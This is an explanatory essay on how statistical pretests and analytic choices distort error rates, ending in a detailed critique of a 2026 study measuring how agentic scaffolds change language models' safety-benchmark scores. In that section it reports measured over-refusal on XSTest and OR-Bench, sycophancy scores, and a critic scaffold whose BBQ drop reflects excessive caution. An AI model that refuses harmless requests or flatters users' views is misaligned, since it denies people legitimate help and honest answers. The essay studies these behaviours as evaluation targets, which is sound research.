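A normality pretest can keep the error rate tolerable and still not be useful. *Against normality testing* (2023) points out that departures from normality harm the main test more when they are large, but less when the sample is large. A normality test's p-value, however, falls as either the departure or the sample grows. The pretest therefore rejects normality in large samples, where non-normality hardly affects the t test, and often passes small samples in which it could cause trouble.

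### Pretests that raise the overall error rate

The standard t test also assumes that the two groups have equal variances. Welch's version doesn't, and some researchers pretest for equal variances to choose between the two. According to Rochon and colleagues, Zimmerman studied this practice and concluded that choosing a test by inspecting the sample neither maintains the significance level nor protects power.

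For example, suppose two groups have equal true averages, but one has 100 people and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has 20 people and a standard deviation of 1.3. The standard t test gives false positives about 10% of the time, because it underestimates the noise in the smaller group. A pretest at the 5% level misses the unequal variances about two times in three. If analysts use the standard test when the pretest passes and Welch's test when it fails, the false positive rate is about 10% in the first case and about 2% in the second, or 7% to 8% overall. Using Welch's test every time would keep the rate at about 5%.

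Kabaila, Mainzer and Farchione (2014), in *The impact of a Hausman pretest, applied to panel data*, found a larger effect. Panel data follow the same people over several periods. A random-effects model uses both differences between people and changes within each person, which makes it precise but can bias it. A fixed-effects model uses only the changes within each person. Analysts often choose between these models with a Hausman test, which checks for the bias. With 100 people, three periods and a pretest at the 5% level, the coverage of a 95% interval fell to about 75% in the worst case. A pretest at the 50% level brought coverage much closer to 95%.

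Using a pretest to choose between two main tests can raise the overall error rate, even when each main test is valid on its own. *A two-step approach for analyzing time to event data under non-proportional hazards* (2024) examined pretests of whether the ratio between two groups' event rates stays constant over time. When the two groups had identical survival curves, the two-step procedures generally didn't keep their stated error rates.

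Judging the assumption from a graph causes the same problem. García-Pérez (2012) argues in *Statistical Conclusion Validity* that the harm comes from using the data to choose the analysis, whether or not the check is a formal test.

### Difference-in-differences and parallel trends

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a change that reaches one group but not another. Suppose a company switches on a safety filter for its chatbot in July in one country but not in another. Between June and July, harmful answers per 10,000 conversations fall from 50 to 42 in the first country and from 40 to 38 in the second. The rate fell by 8 in the first country and by 2 in the second, so the method estimates that the filter reduced the rate by 6.

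This estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that the first country's rate would also have fallen by 2 without the filter. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, but analysts can check whether the two countries' rates were moving in parallel before July. They often use an event-study plot, which shows the estimated difference between the groups in each period, relative to a reference period such as the last one before the change. If none of the earlier differences is significant, many analysts treat the assumption as plausible.

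In *Pretest with Caution*, Roth (2022) searched three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 70 papers with such a plot. The data were unavailable for 43, and Roth excluded another 15, mostly because they lacked standard errors or a suitable reference period. None of the remaining 12 discussed how large an earlier difference in trends its data could rule out.

Roth kept each paper's standard errors and number of periods, and calculated what would happen if the two groups had been drifting apart at a constant rate. The pretest passed if no estimate from before the change was individually significant. A drift that the pretest would detect 80% of the time often produced a bias about as large as the paper's published effect.

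Even a drift that the pretest would detect only half the time could make 95% intervals very unreliable. In the worst of the 12 cases, the interval contained the true effect in 24% of all datasets, and in only 13% of those that passed the pretest. In another case, though, coverage was higher among the datasets that passed (72%) than among all datasets (51%).

### Why passing can make the bias worse

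Suppose the filter does nothing, but the first country's rate was already falling by 4 a month relative to the second country's. The analyst compares May with June as the pretest and June with July as the main estimate, and each comparison has a standard error of 2.

| | All datasets | Pretest passes | Pretest fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of datasets | 100% | 48% | 52% |
| Average estimated effect | −4.0 | −4.8 | −3.2 |
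| 95% interval contains the true effect (zero) | 48% | 31% | 65% |

Part of the problem is low power. The pretest and the main estimate are equally noisy, and the drift affects both by the same amount, so if the pretest detects the drift only about half the time, the main interval wrongly excludes zero about half the time. The bias grows with more months after the change because the drift accumulates. A steady drift is easier to detect when there are more months of data before the change.

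The rest arises because the pretest and the main test both use the June figures, which makes their estimates correlated. The pretest tends to pass when random variation makes the first country's June rate too high, because that hides the fall from May to June. The same error makes the fall from June to July look larger. If the random variation is independent and equally large each month, the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5.

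Roth derives a general formula for the average estimate among datasets that pass:

average estimate = true effect + bias from the trend + (covariance ÷ variance of the pretest estimate) × (shift in the pretest estimate caused by selecting passes)

In the filter example, keeping only the cases that pass the pretest lowers the average pretest estimate from 4 to about 2.35, a shift of −1.65. The formula gives 0 − 4 + 0.5 × (−1.65), or −4.8. An analyst who sees the pretest pass is therefore more likely to conclude that a useless filter works.

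Roth proves that passing the pretest always makes the bias worse if the difference in trends keeps moving in one direction and the estimates have equal variances and equal positive correlations. In the 12 papers, for drifts that the pretest would detect half the time, selecting analyses that passed increased the bias by as much as 103% for the first period after the change and 48% for the average effect over all later periods. Selection made the bias worse in most of the papers, but in one it reduced the first-period bias by 29%.

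Roth's sample includes only published papers. If journals prefer papers whose pretests pass, the sample may contain too many studies with weak pretests. The calculations also assume straight-line drift. Drift that speeds up would be harder to detect beforehand and would bias the estimates more afterward. The reverse is true of drift that levels off.

### The case for testing trends anyway

Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) accept in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* that passing a pretest for trends can increase the bias of an individual study. They still call pretesting "usually a good idea—but not always", because it also removes some biased studies.

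They imagine a pool of possible studies in which a share θ has diverging trends and the rest are unbiased. If the pretest catches half the biased studies and rarely rejects an unbiased one, screening reduces the average bias as long as

bias of the biased studies that pass ÷ their original bias < 2 − θ

In the filter example, this ratio is 4.8 ÷ 4, or 1.2, so screening reduces the average bias if fewer than 80% of studies have diverging trends. If selection adds 48% to a study's bias, the limit is 52%. If it adds 103%, the ratio is above 2, and screening increases the average bias whatever share of studies have diverging trends.

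Abadie and colleagues also ran simulations based on US divorce laws, with diverging trends in half the studies. Pretesting reduced the average bias of their regression estimates, but the pretest was unreliable. The baseline version rejected 14.6% of the studies with parallel trends, compared with a nominal error rate of 5%. A bootstrap version lowered that to 4.9%, but it detected only 31% of the diverging trends, while the baseline version detected 50%.

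Roth's model also shows this trade-off, so the two papers' findings differ less than their advice suggests. Screening can improve a body of research on average while making the surviving biased studies worse. A regulator who reads one report on one filter benefits from screening only as far as a pass makes diverging trends less likely. In the filter example, if half of such studies have diverging trends before screening, a pass lowers the probability of diverging trends only to about 34%.

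Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, go further and argue that preliminary tests should play a central role. They replace the parallel trends assumption with the assumption that, if the earlier difference in trends is below a level chosen in advance, the later difference is no worse than the earlier one. If the data pass a pretest of that condition, the analyst widens the confidence interval to allow for the largest bias the assumption permits. Mikhaeil and Harshaw prove that, in large samples, these intervals keep their coverage among datasets that pass, provided the true difference isn't too close to the chosen level.

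They apply the method to a Vietnamese reform that abolished some local councils. Two of the three outcomes passed the pretest. The intervals for those two were wider than the conventional ones and included zero. The third outcome, whether a commune had an agricultural centre, failed, so they reported no estimate. The method corrects the statistical problem that Roth identified, but the analyst still has to defend the chosen level and the assumption that small earlier differences stay small.

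### Putting the burden of proof on the assumption

The null hypothesis of an ordinary pretest is that trends are parallel, so a small or noisy study passes easily. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is instead that the trends differ by at least a chosen margin, and the study passes only if the data reject that hypothesis.

*Nothing to See Here?* (Bilinski and Hatfield, 2018) proposes this approach for difference-in-differences. A 2026 revision reviews 51 medical studies that used difference-in-differences. In 27, the researchers plotted the data and concluded that the trends looked parallel. In 18, they tested for a difference in slopes and took a non-significant result as evidence that there was none.

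Suppose the company in the filter example has to show that the earlier difference in trends was smaller than 2 a month. In a standard equivalence test at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −2 and 2. With a standard error of 2, the interval extends 3.3 either side of the estimate, so the study can't pass whatever the estimate. If more data reduced the standard error to 0.5, a study with parallel trends would pass about 98% of the time and one with a drift of 4 would almost never pass. The same rule would have prevented the evaluator who pooled 200 human grades with an LLM judge's from doing so, because those data were too noisy to show that the judge's bias was below 3 percentage points.

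The margin is hard to choose for a slope, so Bilinski and Hatfield set it in terms of the treatment effect. They estimate the effect twice, once assuming parallel trends and once allowing a difference in trends, and test whether the two estimates differ by less than the margin. If the drift is steady, the estimates differ by the monthly drift times half the number of months. Over 12 months, a drift of 0.5 a month changes the estimated effect by 3.

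They also prove that this screening adds no bias under several common assumptions about the errors, such as independent errors with equal variance. In that case, the estimate that assumes parallel trends is uncorrelated with the quantity they test. This is partly because they compare the later months with the average of all the earlier months rather than with June alone. A study that passes still has any bias it had before, and a generous margin would allow a large bias. The margin therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result.

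### Mayo's independence argument and the goodness-of-fit paradox

The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends testing assumptions in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), arguing that a pretest doesn't distort the error rates of later tests if it is independent of the main question. In a review included in Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019), *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*, the statistician Christian Hennig agrees that exact independence would solve the problem. But he says the vast majority of such tests don't have it, so statisticians have to investigate the effect of pretesting case by case.

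If an analyst uses a model only when the data pass a test of it, the data that reach the main analysis no longer follow the model, even if it was correct to begin with. Hennig calls this the goodness-of-fit paradox. *Frequentism-as-model* (Hennig, 2020) gives the example of a sample of independent observations that is on the borderline of passing before the last one arrives. The last observation must fit well for the sample to pass, so the observations in passing samples depend on each other. Hennig adds that selecting samples this way usually does little harm when the model was correct, but when the model was wrong in a way that matters, it often doesn't help the main method and sometimes makes it perform worse.

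If the data are normal, the shape of the residuals is independent of the t statistic, as Mayo's argument requires. In their simulations, Rochon and colleagues accordingly found false-positive rates of 4.5% to 5.3% among normal samples whose residuals passed the pretest. With exponential data, the two are no longer independent, and the same kind of pretest produced the 79.2%. Researchers run the pretest because the data might not be normal, so they cannot assume the independence that Mayo's argument requires.

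### The two-stage crossover trial

In a crossover trial, each person receives two treatments in random order. Comparing each person with themselves makes the estimate precise, but the first treatment may still have an effect during the second period, and this carryover can bias the comparison. The two-stage analysis first tests for carryover, typically at the 10% level. If the test finds no significant carryover, researchers use both periods. Otherwise, they use only the first period and compare the people who received one treatment with those who received the other.

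If the treatments are equally effective, there is no carryover, and each person's two measurements correlate at 0.7, then 90% of trials pass the pretest. In those trials, the comparison within each person keeps its 5% error rate because it is independent of the pretest.

The carryover test compares the two groups' total scores, and the fallback compares their first-period scores. If one group happens to contain people with higher scores, both comparisons will show a difference. In the other 10% of cases, where the pretest fails, the fallback therefore gives a false positive about 43% of the time. The overall false positive rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 43%, or about 9%, although each analysis would have a 5% rate if the researchers had chosen it in advance. The statistician Peter Freeman concluded in 1989 that the two-stage analysis was too misleading for practical use.

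### When a pretest is harmless

When a pretest chooses between two tests that are each valid without it, and each is run at the 5% level, the overall error rate can reach at most 10%. The crossover trial comes close to that limit because the pretest and the fallback are strongly correlated. The normality routine stays near 5%, and Rochon and colleagues say the worst criticism of it is that it is unnecessary. They recommend using a nonparametric test such as Mann-Whitney from the start if a t test seems doubtful. They also suggest basing assumptions on earlier trials or pilot studies instead of the data being analysed.

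When one of the possible analyses could be seriously biased, the pretest needs to detect any bias large enough to matter. An equivalence test with a justified margin can do this if the study is large enough. The pretest should also be uncorrelated with the estimate that follows, even when the assumption being tested is false. Otherwise, keeping only the results that pass the pretest could add to the remaining bias.

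A pretest can even help when an analyst faces a mixture of datasets, some that satisfy an assumption and some that don't. Hennig reports that he and Shamsudheen showed theoretically in 2019 that, under certain conditions and for some mixtures, choosing between two tests with a pretest gives more power than always using either one. Earlier studies had missed this advantage because they mostly considered only the extremes, where the assumption held in every dataset or in none.

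Before seeing the data, an analyst can find out which situation applies by simulating the whole procedure, including cases where the assumption fails. Often a simpler option is to use a method that stays reliable when the assumption fails, as García-Pérez recommends. An example is Welch's test when the variances may be unequal.

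## A safety benchmark study analysed in 384 ways

A pretest settles one choice, but a safety evaluation usually involves dozens. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) lists 29 such choices for a single study of language models. Gringras preregistered the main analysis and reran it in hundreds of versions. The October 2026 version also logs where the study departed from its plan, so readers can trace many of the choices to their effects on the results.

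Gringras writes in a February 2026 post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, that the work was prompted by conflicting results from government AI institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore, which had run the same maths test on the same model. The institutes traced the differences to how they extracted the answers and how long they let the answers be.

### Six models, four benchmarks and three scaffolds

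Evaluators usually send a benchmark question straight to a model and grade the reply. In products, the model often runs inside a scaffold, software that calls it several times, gives it tools or divides up its task. Gringras tested whether safety scores stay the same when a developer adds a scaffold.

The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the answers.

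The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias, TruthfulQA (817) for common misconceptions, and a set of 500 opinion questions for sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever view the user expresses. All three are multiple choice, so a program could compare each answer with a key. The last 500 prompts, from XSTest and OR-Bench, test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look harmful. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the responses to these prompts. Six models each answered all 2,617 questions in four set-ups, which gave 62,808 responses, and 60,112 remained after exclusions.

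Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main statistical model, the scoring rules and a margin for calling a scaffold equivalent to direct prompting. These are the pooled results:

| Set-up | Safe responses | Change from direct | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 75.9% | n/a | n/a |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
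| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

All three changes were significant after a correction for multiple tests. "Safe" means something different on each benchmark. Gringras treats the pooled rate only as a summary, because its reliability is too uncertain to support deployment decisions.

### How an effect can be significant and still negligible

The 0.8-point changes for ReAct and multi-agent were statistically significant, but both scaffolds also passed the registered test of equivalence to direct prompting. Both results can hold because a significance test checks whether the data rule out a change of zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out a change as large as the margin. Gringras set the margin at 2 points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. As with the equivalence test for parallel trends, a scaffold passes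 if its whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The interval was −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for multi-agent, so both intervals exclude zero and stay well above −2.

The study could reach both conclusions only because it was large. ReAct's interval implies a standard error of about 0.27 points, which puts the estimate 2.8 standard errors below zero and 4.6 above the −2 limit. With a sixteenth as many questions, the standard error would be four times as large, and the 90% interval would run from about −2.5 to +1.0, which includes both zero and a 2-point drop.

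The statistical significance of the small effects depends more on how the intervals are calculated than their equivalence does. Every set-up used the same questions, so the main intervals compare different set-ups' answers to the same question. Gringras also calculated intervals that ignore this pairing. These run from −1.7 to +0.2 for ReAct and from −1.8 to +0.1 for multi-agent, so neither effect is significant, but the corresponding 90% intervals still lie within 2 points of zero.

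Whether a scaffold counts as equivalent depends on the margin, and neither would pass if the margin were 1 point instead of 2. A 2-point increase in the rate of unsafe answers is modest if the rate starts at 24%, but it doubles a rate that starts at 2%. A change within the margin can also matter at scale. Over a million queries like these, a 0.8-point drop in the rate of safe answers would mean about 8,000 more unsafe answers.

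Pooling also hides larger changes. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1, and these changes partly cancel when pooled. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test. A developer who read only the pooled verdict could be falsely reassured about using a critic in a product where BBQ's questions are relevant. The drop on BBQ looks more like excessive caution than prejudice, though the scoring counts both as unsafe. The critic reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, but accuracy rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, when the passage was ambiguous and the right answer was "unknown".

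### What the map-reduce score measures

Part of the 7.3-point fall under map-reduce comes from a change to the test itself. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, the sub-questions usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in half the original questions but in only 8 of 423 sub-question prompts. The options reappeared only when the model combined its partial answers.

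In a follow-up on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Gringras restored the answer options, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Whether 7.3 points is the right figure therefore depends on the estimand. It is right for estimating how this map-reduce system scores on these benchmarks, but probably too high as an estimate of how much less safely the models are inclined to behave.

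The average also hides opposite effects in different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce raised the pooled share of non-sycophantic answers by 0.4 points, but it lowered the share by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions. The open-ended versions scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy and 4.8 points higher on BBQ, although the two formats also used different graders. The BBQ gap had been 16.2 points in the February post. It shrank because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%, while the open-ended score stayed at 99.2%.

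### Keywords or an LLM judge

An earlier version of the paper used a keyword classifier to detect refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench, even though the registered plan called for an LLM judge. Gringras later returned to the judge and compared the two methods on five exploratory findings.

| Exploratory finding | Keyword classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in over-refusal under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
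| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Sub-questions whose answers leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Differences in where models refuse within a scaffold | Three distinct types | Distinct only on clear-cut requests |

Only the over-refusal finding was about the same under both scorers. The keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated the other four. The leakage figure would have been a serious false alarm, at 160 of 407 sub-questions under the classifier but 18 under the judge. Models in scaffolds tend to explain their refusals at length, and the classifier misclassified some of those explanations as partial compliance. Across all 11,622 responses, the two scorers had a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

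The judge's grades may also be wrong. Opus 4.6 regraded a sample of 3,451 records and agreed with the judge on 94.7% of them, for a kappa of 0.86. But when GPT-5.2 regraded 50 responses from XSTest and OR-Bench, its kappa with the judge was only 0.49. Different LLM judges can make the same mistakes, and the paper calls for a blinded human regrade as a stronger check.

Errors by the judge matter most for ReAct. Its score fell by 5.2 points on XSTest and OR-Bench and stayed within the margin on each of the other benchmarks, so nearly all of its pooled 0.8-point drop comes from the responses that the judge graded, which are about a fifth of the total. If the judge were 5 points stricter on ReAct's answers than on direct ones, that alone would lower the pooled score by about 1 point.

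### Unreadable, empty and misattributed answers

Sometimes the scoring program couldn't find a valid answer in a response to a multiple-choice question. Gringras counted these responses as unsafe, following the intention-to-treat principle from clinical trials, in which researchers keep every participant in the group they were assigned to. The alternative is to leave these responses out.

Counting unreadable answers as unsafe, rather than leaving them out, reverses one result. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the program failed to read 1.0% of Gemini's direct answers and 3.4% of its ReAct answers. ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points when these answers were counted as unsafe and raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out. For Opus 4.6 under map-reduce, leaving out the unreadable answers shrank the drop from 14.7 points to 10.7. Counting them as unsafe makes sense for someone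 who wants to know how often the whole system fails to give a usable safe answer. Someone who wants to know about the model's biases has more reason to exclude them, but the remaining answers may not be typical.

The 2,696 exclusions had several causes:

| Reason for exclusion | Responses |
|---|---|
| A different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered the sycophancy questions | 2,000 |
| The response was empty | 625 |
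| The stored GPT-5.2 prompt belonged to another question | 66 |
| The judge failed and could not regrade the response | 5 |

The first exclusion is hard to dispute, because those answers came from a model outside the study, but it changed the results. In the February post, which included those answers, all three scaffolds appeared to reduce sycophancy by 2.1 to 2.5 points. In the October version, only the multi-agent scaffold's 2.1-point improvement is significant, and the other two changes are below half a point.

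Excluding the empty responses is more debatable. The registered rules required it, but 519 of the 625 had reached the output length limit, which suggests that the model ran out of space before answering. In the extreme case where all 625 came from one scaffold and counted as unsafe, they would have lowered its pooled rate by about 3 points. The real effect was probably much smaller, but even a small effect could change a 0.8-point result.

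### Dropping one model and adding another

Because Opus 4.6 had helped build the evaluation software, Gringras repeated the main analysis without that model. The map-reduce effect shrank from −7.3 to −5.6 points and remained highly significant. ReAct's effect shrank to −0.5, with a corrected p-value of 0.16. The multi-agent effect changed little, from −0.84 to −0.75, but its corrected p-value rose from 0.017 to 0.086.

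The multi-agent scaffold's effect lost significance partly because the analysis had fewer responses and partly because of the Holm correction. The Holm method doubles the second-smallest of three p-values, so the uncorrected value must have been about 0.043, just under the usual threshold. Although the effect is not significant without Opus, writing that it "disappears" would be misleading about its size.

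Dropping GPT-5.2, which didn't allow the evaluator to control its randomness, also removed the significance of both small effects. Dropping Gemini removed ReAct's.

The registered plan had five models, and Gringras added a sixth, Mistral Large 2, before unblinding. Mistral's score fell by 2.8 points under ReAct and 3.9 under multi-agent, some of the largest drops among the six models. Based on the published results for each model, the pooled changes without Mistral would be about −0.3 for ReAct and −0.2 for multi-agent, compared with about −7.5 for map-reduce. Mistral therefore accounts for most of the small ReAct and multi-agent effects. The timing makes it unlikely that Gringras added it to get that result, but the conclusion would probably have been different without it.

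### Departures from the registered plan

The paper lists nine deviations from the preregistration. Four no longer apply because Gringras later followed the plan, as with the LLM judge. The other five concern the added model, the statistical method, the output limit, prompt length and the number of alternative analyses.

The registered method was a mixed model, which gives every question its own difficulty and estimates a scaffold's effect on a question of a given difficulty. Gringras instead used a logistic regression that estimates an average effect and adjusts the standard errors because answers to the same question are related. Gringras didn't fit a matching mixed model to the data, so the paper doesn't compare the two methods. Their odds ratios wouldn't be directly comparable anyway, because a mixed model's are usually further from 1. The choice of method affects only the odds ratios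 and p-values, not the changes in percentage points, which are simple differences between the safe rates.

A configuration error limited every response to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), although the plan allowed 2,048 for scaffolds. The lower limit could have made scaffolds look worse by cutting off longer answers. The main analysis also used only the short version of each prompt, a restriction the plan hadn't specified.

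The 500 questions registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to ask about facts, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a common component of language models. In the biggest change to the materials, made through an addendum, Gringras replaced them with opinion questions after early data collection had begun and kept the originals as a control. Gelman and Loken's argument about forking paths gives grounds to suspect this kind of change, but there was a strong reason for it unrelated to the results. The change also hardly affects the main finding. Under map-reduce, the net change was −0.8 points on the original questions and +0.4 on the new ones, so using the originals would have moved the pooled effect by only about 0.2 points.

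Finally, the plan included a specification curve with about 1,000 to 2,000 versions of the analysis. Gringras ran 18 versions for the main curve and 384 for an exploratory one.

### How to build a specification curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed the method in *Specification Curve* (2015), later published as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). The method is closely related to Steegen and colleagues' multiverse analysis. According to FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, the two differ in how researchers plot the results and in the use of formal tests to interpret them.

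The analyst begins by listing the open choices and the defensible options for each. For the main curve, Gringras used three:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | All four; without sycophancy; without XSTest and OR-Bench |
| Models | All six; without Opus 4.6; without DeepSeek |
| Unreadable answers | Count as unsafe; leave out |

Each combination is one version, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions. The analyst should then remove any that are invalid, don't fit the research question or duplicate another.

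The analyst then runs every version and records the estimate, which in Gringras's study is an odds ratio. The odds of a safe answer are the number of safe answers divided by the number of unsafe ones, so direct prompting's safe-answer rate of 75.9% corresponds to odds of 3.1, and map-reduce's 68.6% to odds of 2.2. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 0.69. The main regression gives 0.64 instead because it compares answers within the same model and benchmark. A ratio below 1 means the scaffold lowered measured safety.

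Next, the analyst sorts the versions by their estimates and plots them from left to right to produce the curve. A grid below the curve marks the options used for each point. If all the versions without Opus 4.6 sit at one end, for example, the choice of models affects the estimate.

The last step is a joint test of the whole curve. *Specification curve analysis (SCA) tutorial* (2019) recommends permutation, shuffling the data so that any real effect disappears. In this study, the analyst could toss a coin for each model and question to decide whether to swap the labels "direct" and "map-reduce". Running all 18 versions on the shuffled data gives one curve that could have arisen by chance. After 500 shuffles, the analyst can count how many of these curves have a median effect as large as the real one. Because every shuffled dataset is analysed in all 18 versions, the test allows for the overlap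 between them.

Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on three published findings. One was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

### The 18-version and 384-version curves

In the main curve, map-reduce lowered measured safety in all 18 versions, and every result was significant. The odds ratios ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, with a median of 0.62.

The exploratory curve varied nine choices across five models, giving 384 versions of the analysis, and 256 of these included map-reduce. The odds ratio was below 1 in 249 of those 256, and the drop was significant in 233 (91%). The median odds ratio was 0.76, so the typical effect was weaker than in the main curve.

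The small effects were much less stable. In the main curve, the multi-agent result was significant in 15 versions and the ReAct result in 12. In at least two of those 12, ReAct improved measured safety instead of reducing it. This reversal is plausible because the results by benchmark imply that leaving out XSTest and OR-Bench would change ReAct's pooled effect from −0.8 points to about +0.2.

In the exploratory curve, the multi-agent scaffold significantly improved measured safety in 74.2% of versions. A reader who saw only the main analysis would instead conclude that adding a critic does slight harm. Because the sign of the pooled multi-agent effect is so unstable, the safest conclusion is that the effect is small.

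The claim that the effect is smaller than 2 points has more support, but neither curve tests it directly, because both report odds ratios and significance. The claim may also be close to failing in some versions of the analysis. The results by benchmark imply that without the sycophancy questions, the multi-agent effect would be about −1.4 points, with a 90% interval reaching almost to −2.

Gringras had planned 500 permutations but reports no joint test for either curve. This matters little for map-reduce, because the main effect is large and its p-value is very small. A joint test would have been more useful for ReAct and multi-agent, where a count of significant versions is hard to interpret.

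### Weak, overlapping and missing versions

Counting versions gives each one the same weight, however weak the reasons for it. This also makes the count easy to manipulate. Suppose a model fails a safety threshold under a strict grader and passes under a lenient one, so it fails in half of the versions. If the developer adds three more lenient graders, it fails in only a fifth, although nothing about the model has changed. The passing result then looks more robust, which could give false reassurance.

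Counts can also mislead because the versions overlap. In Gringras's study, the versions without the sycophancy questions still use 83% of the responses, so their agreement with the versions that include them is weak confirmation. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that 198 of 200 estimates were negative but doesn't count the significant ones as evidence, because the versions are highly dependent on each other.

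A permutation test allows for the overlap, but it doesn't determine what the curve estimates. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022) objects to testing the median of a curve that combines different treatments and outcomes, since the effects may differ and the overall summary can be severely misleading. The same concern applies to Gringras's main curve. It combines choices about missing data, such as leaving out unreadable answers, with choices that change what "safety" means, such as leaving out a whole benchmark, so its median doesn't correspond to any single estimand.

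Large curves are also hard to read. Every extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of versions, so 29 such choices would produce more than 500 million. *IPMAN* (2026) notes that Simonsohn and colleagues' example had 1,728 versions, of which they plotted only 250. In the full plot, matching an estimate with the choices behind it is nearly impossible. Some critics therefore prefer a few well-justified analyses. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) cites Del Giudice and Gangestad, and Auspurg, for the view that a smaller set grounded in theory often gives clearer insights.

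The most serious limitation of a specification curve is that it can include only the choices its author thought of. While testing commercial scaffolds, Gringras found a 48-point difference between two of them on one benchmark. The scoring program looked for a single capital letter and read the "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" as an answer. Fixing the bug reduced the difference to 15 points. The specification curve hadn't revealed the error, and Gringras found it by reading the raw responses.

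The main curve also did not vary the method of calculating standard errors. The original method did not account for the same questions appearing in every set-up. When Gringras corrected this, 13 of the 54 results became significant, all of them for ReAct or multi-agent. This raised the number of significant results for those two scaffolds from 14 to 27 out of 36. The curve had no option that left out Mistral either, although removing it would probably shrink both small effects more than removing Opus 4.6 does.

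Other omitted choices concern how evaluators collect the responses. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT on questions from BBQ and another safety benchmark, through both the public chat page and the programming interface that evaluators normally use. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, and asking the same question three times produced inconsistent answers for up to 21% of prompts. Rerunning an analysis on stored responses can't reveal either kind of variation.

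### Finding the choices that matter

Rewolinski and colleagues answer some of these objections with a framework called DECIDE, which measures how much each choice changes the result rather than counting how many versions agree. The analyst changes one choice while holding the others fixed, and records how much the result changes. The analyst repeats this for every combination of the other choices, then summarises the changes to get the importance of that choice.

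Gringras's published figures are enough for a small example. Take the choice between counting unreadable answers as unsafe and leaving them out, and compare ReAct's effect on the multiple-choice benchmarks for each model:

| Model | Counted as unsafe | Left out | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −1.2 | −1.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.6 | +0.6 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.9 | +4.1 | 0.2 |
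| Llama 4 | +3.0 | +2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −1.3 | −0.6 | 0.7 |

The average movement is 0.7 points, and the largest is 2.2. An evaluator interested in the typical model could treat this choice as minor, but one deciding whether to deploy Gemini could not. DECIDE suits both purposes because the analyst can summarise the movements by their average or maximum.

Rewolinski and colleagues show how much rankings by average effect and by maximum effect can differ. They construct a multiverse of 4,096 versions in which one choice lowers accuracy by 30 points, but only when six other choices each take a particular value. That happens in only 32 versions, so the choice ranks last of twelve by average effect, even though it ranks first by maximum effect. Ranking by maximum effect may be more useful for a safety evaluation, where a rare combination of settings could cause a serious failure.

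The framework also detects choices that matter only in combination. A common alternative is a regression that predicts the result from the choices, but a simple regression assumes that each choice has the same effect regardless of the others. One reanalysis examined a disputed study of whether hurricanes with female names are deadlier. The choice of whether to put storm damage on a logarithmic scale ranked third of seven under DECIDE but last in the regression, because it raised the estimate in some versions of the analysis and lowered it in others.

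DECIDE can also give less weight to less plausible versions. This answers the complaint about equal counting, but an analyst who chooses the weights after seeing the results has another way to influence the conclusion. The framework also can't account for choices missing from the analysis, and Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a choice or an option can change the ranking of the rest.

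### One author and a tested model that helped build the test

Gringras is the paper's only author, so one person decided which deviations were justified, which versions were defensible and when an unexpected result was a bug. Gringras also used language models substantially for the software, the statistical analysis and the writing. Others can check this work using the public registration, data and code, but that doesn't replace a second analyst making the choices independently.

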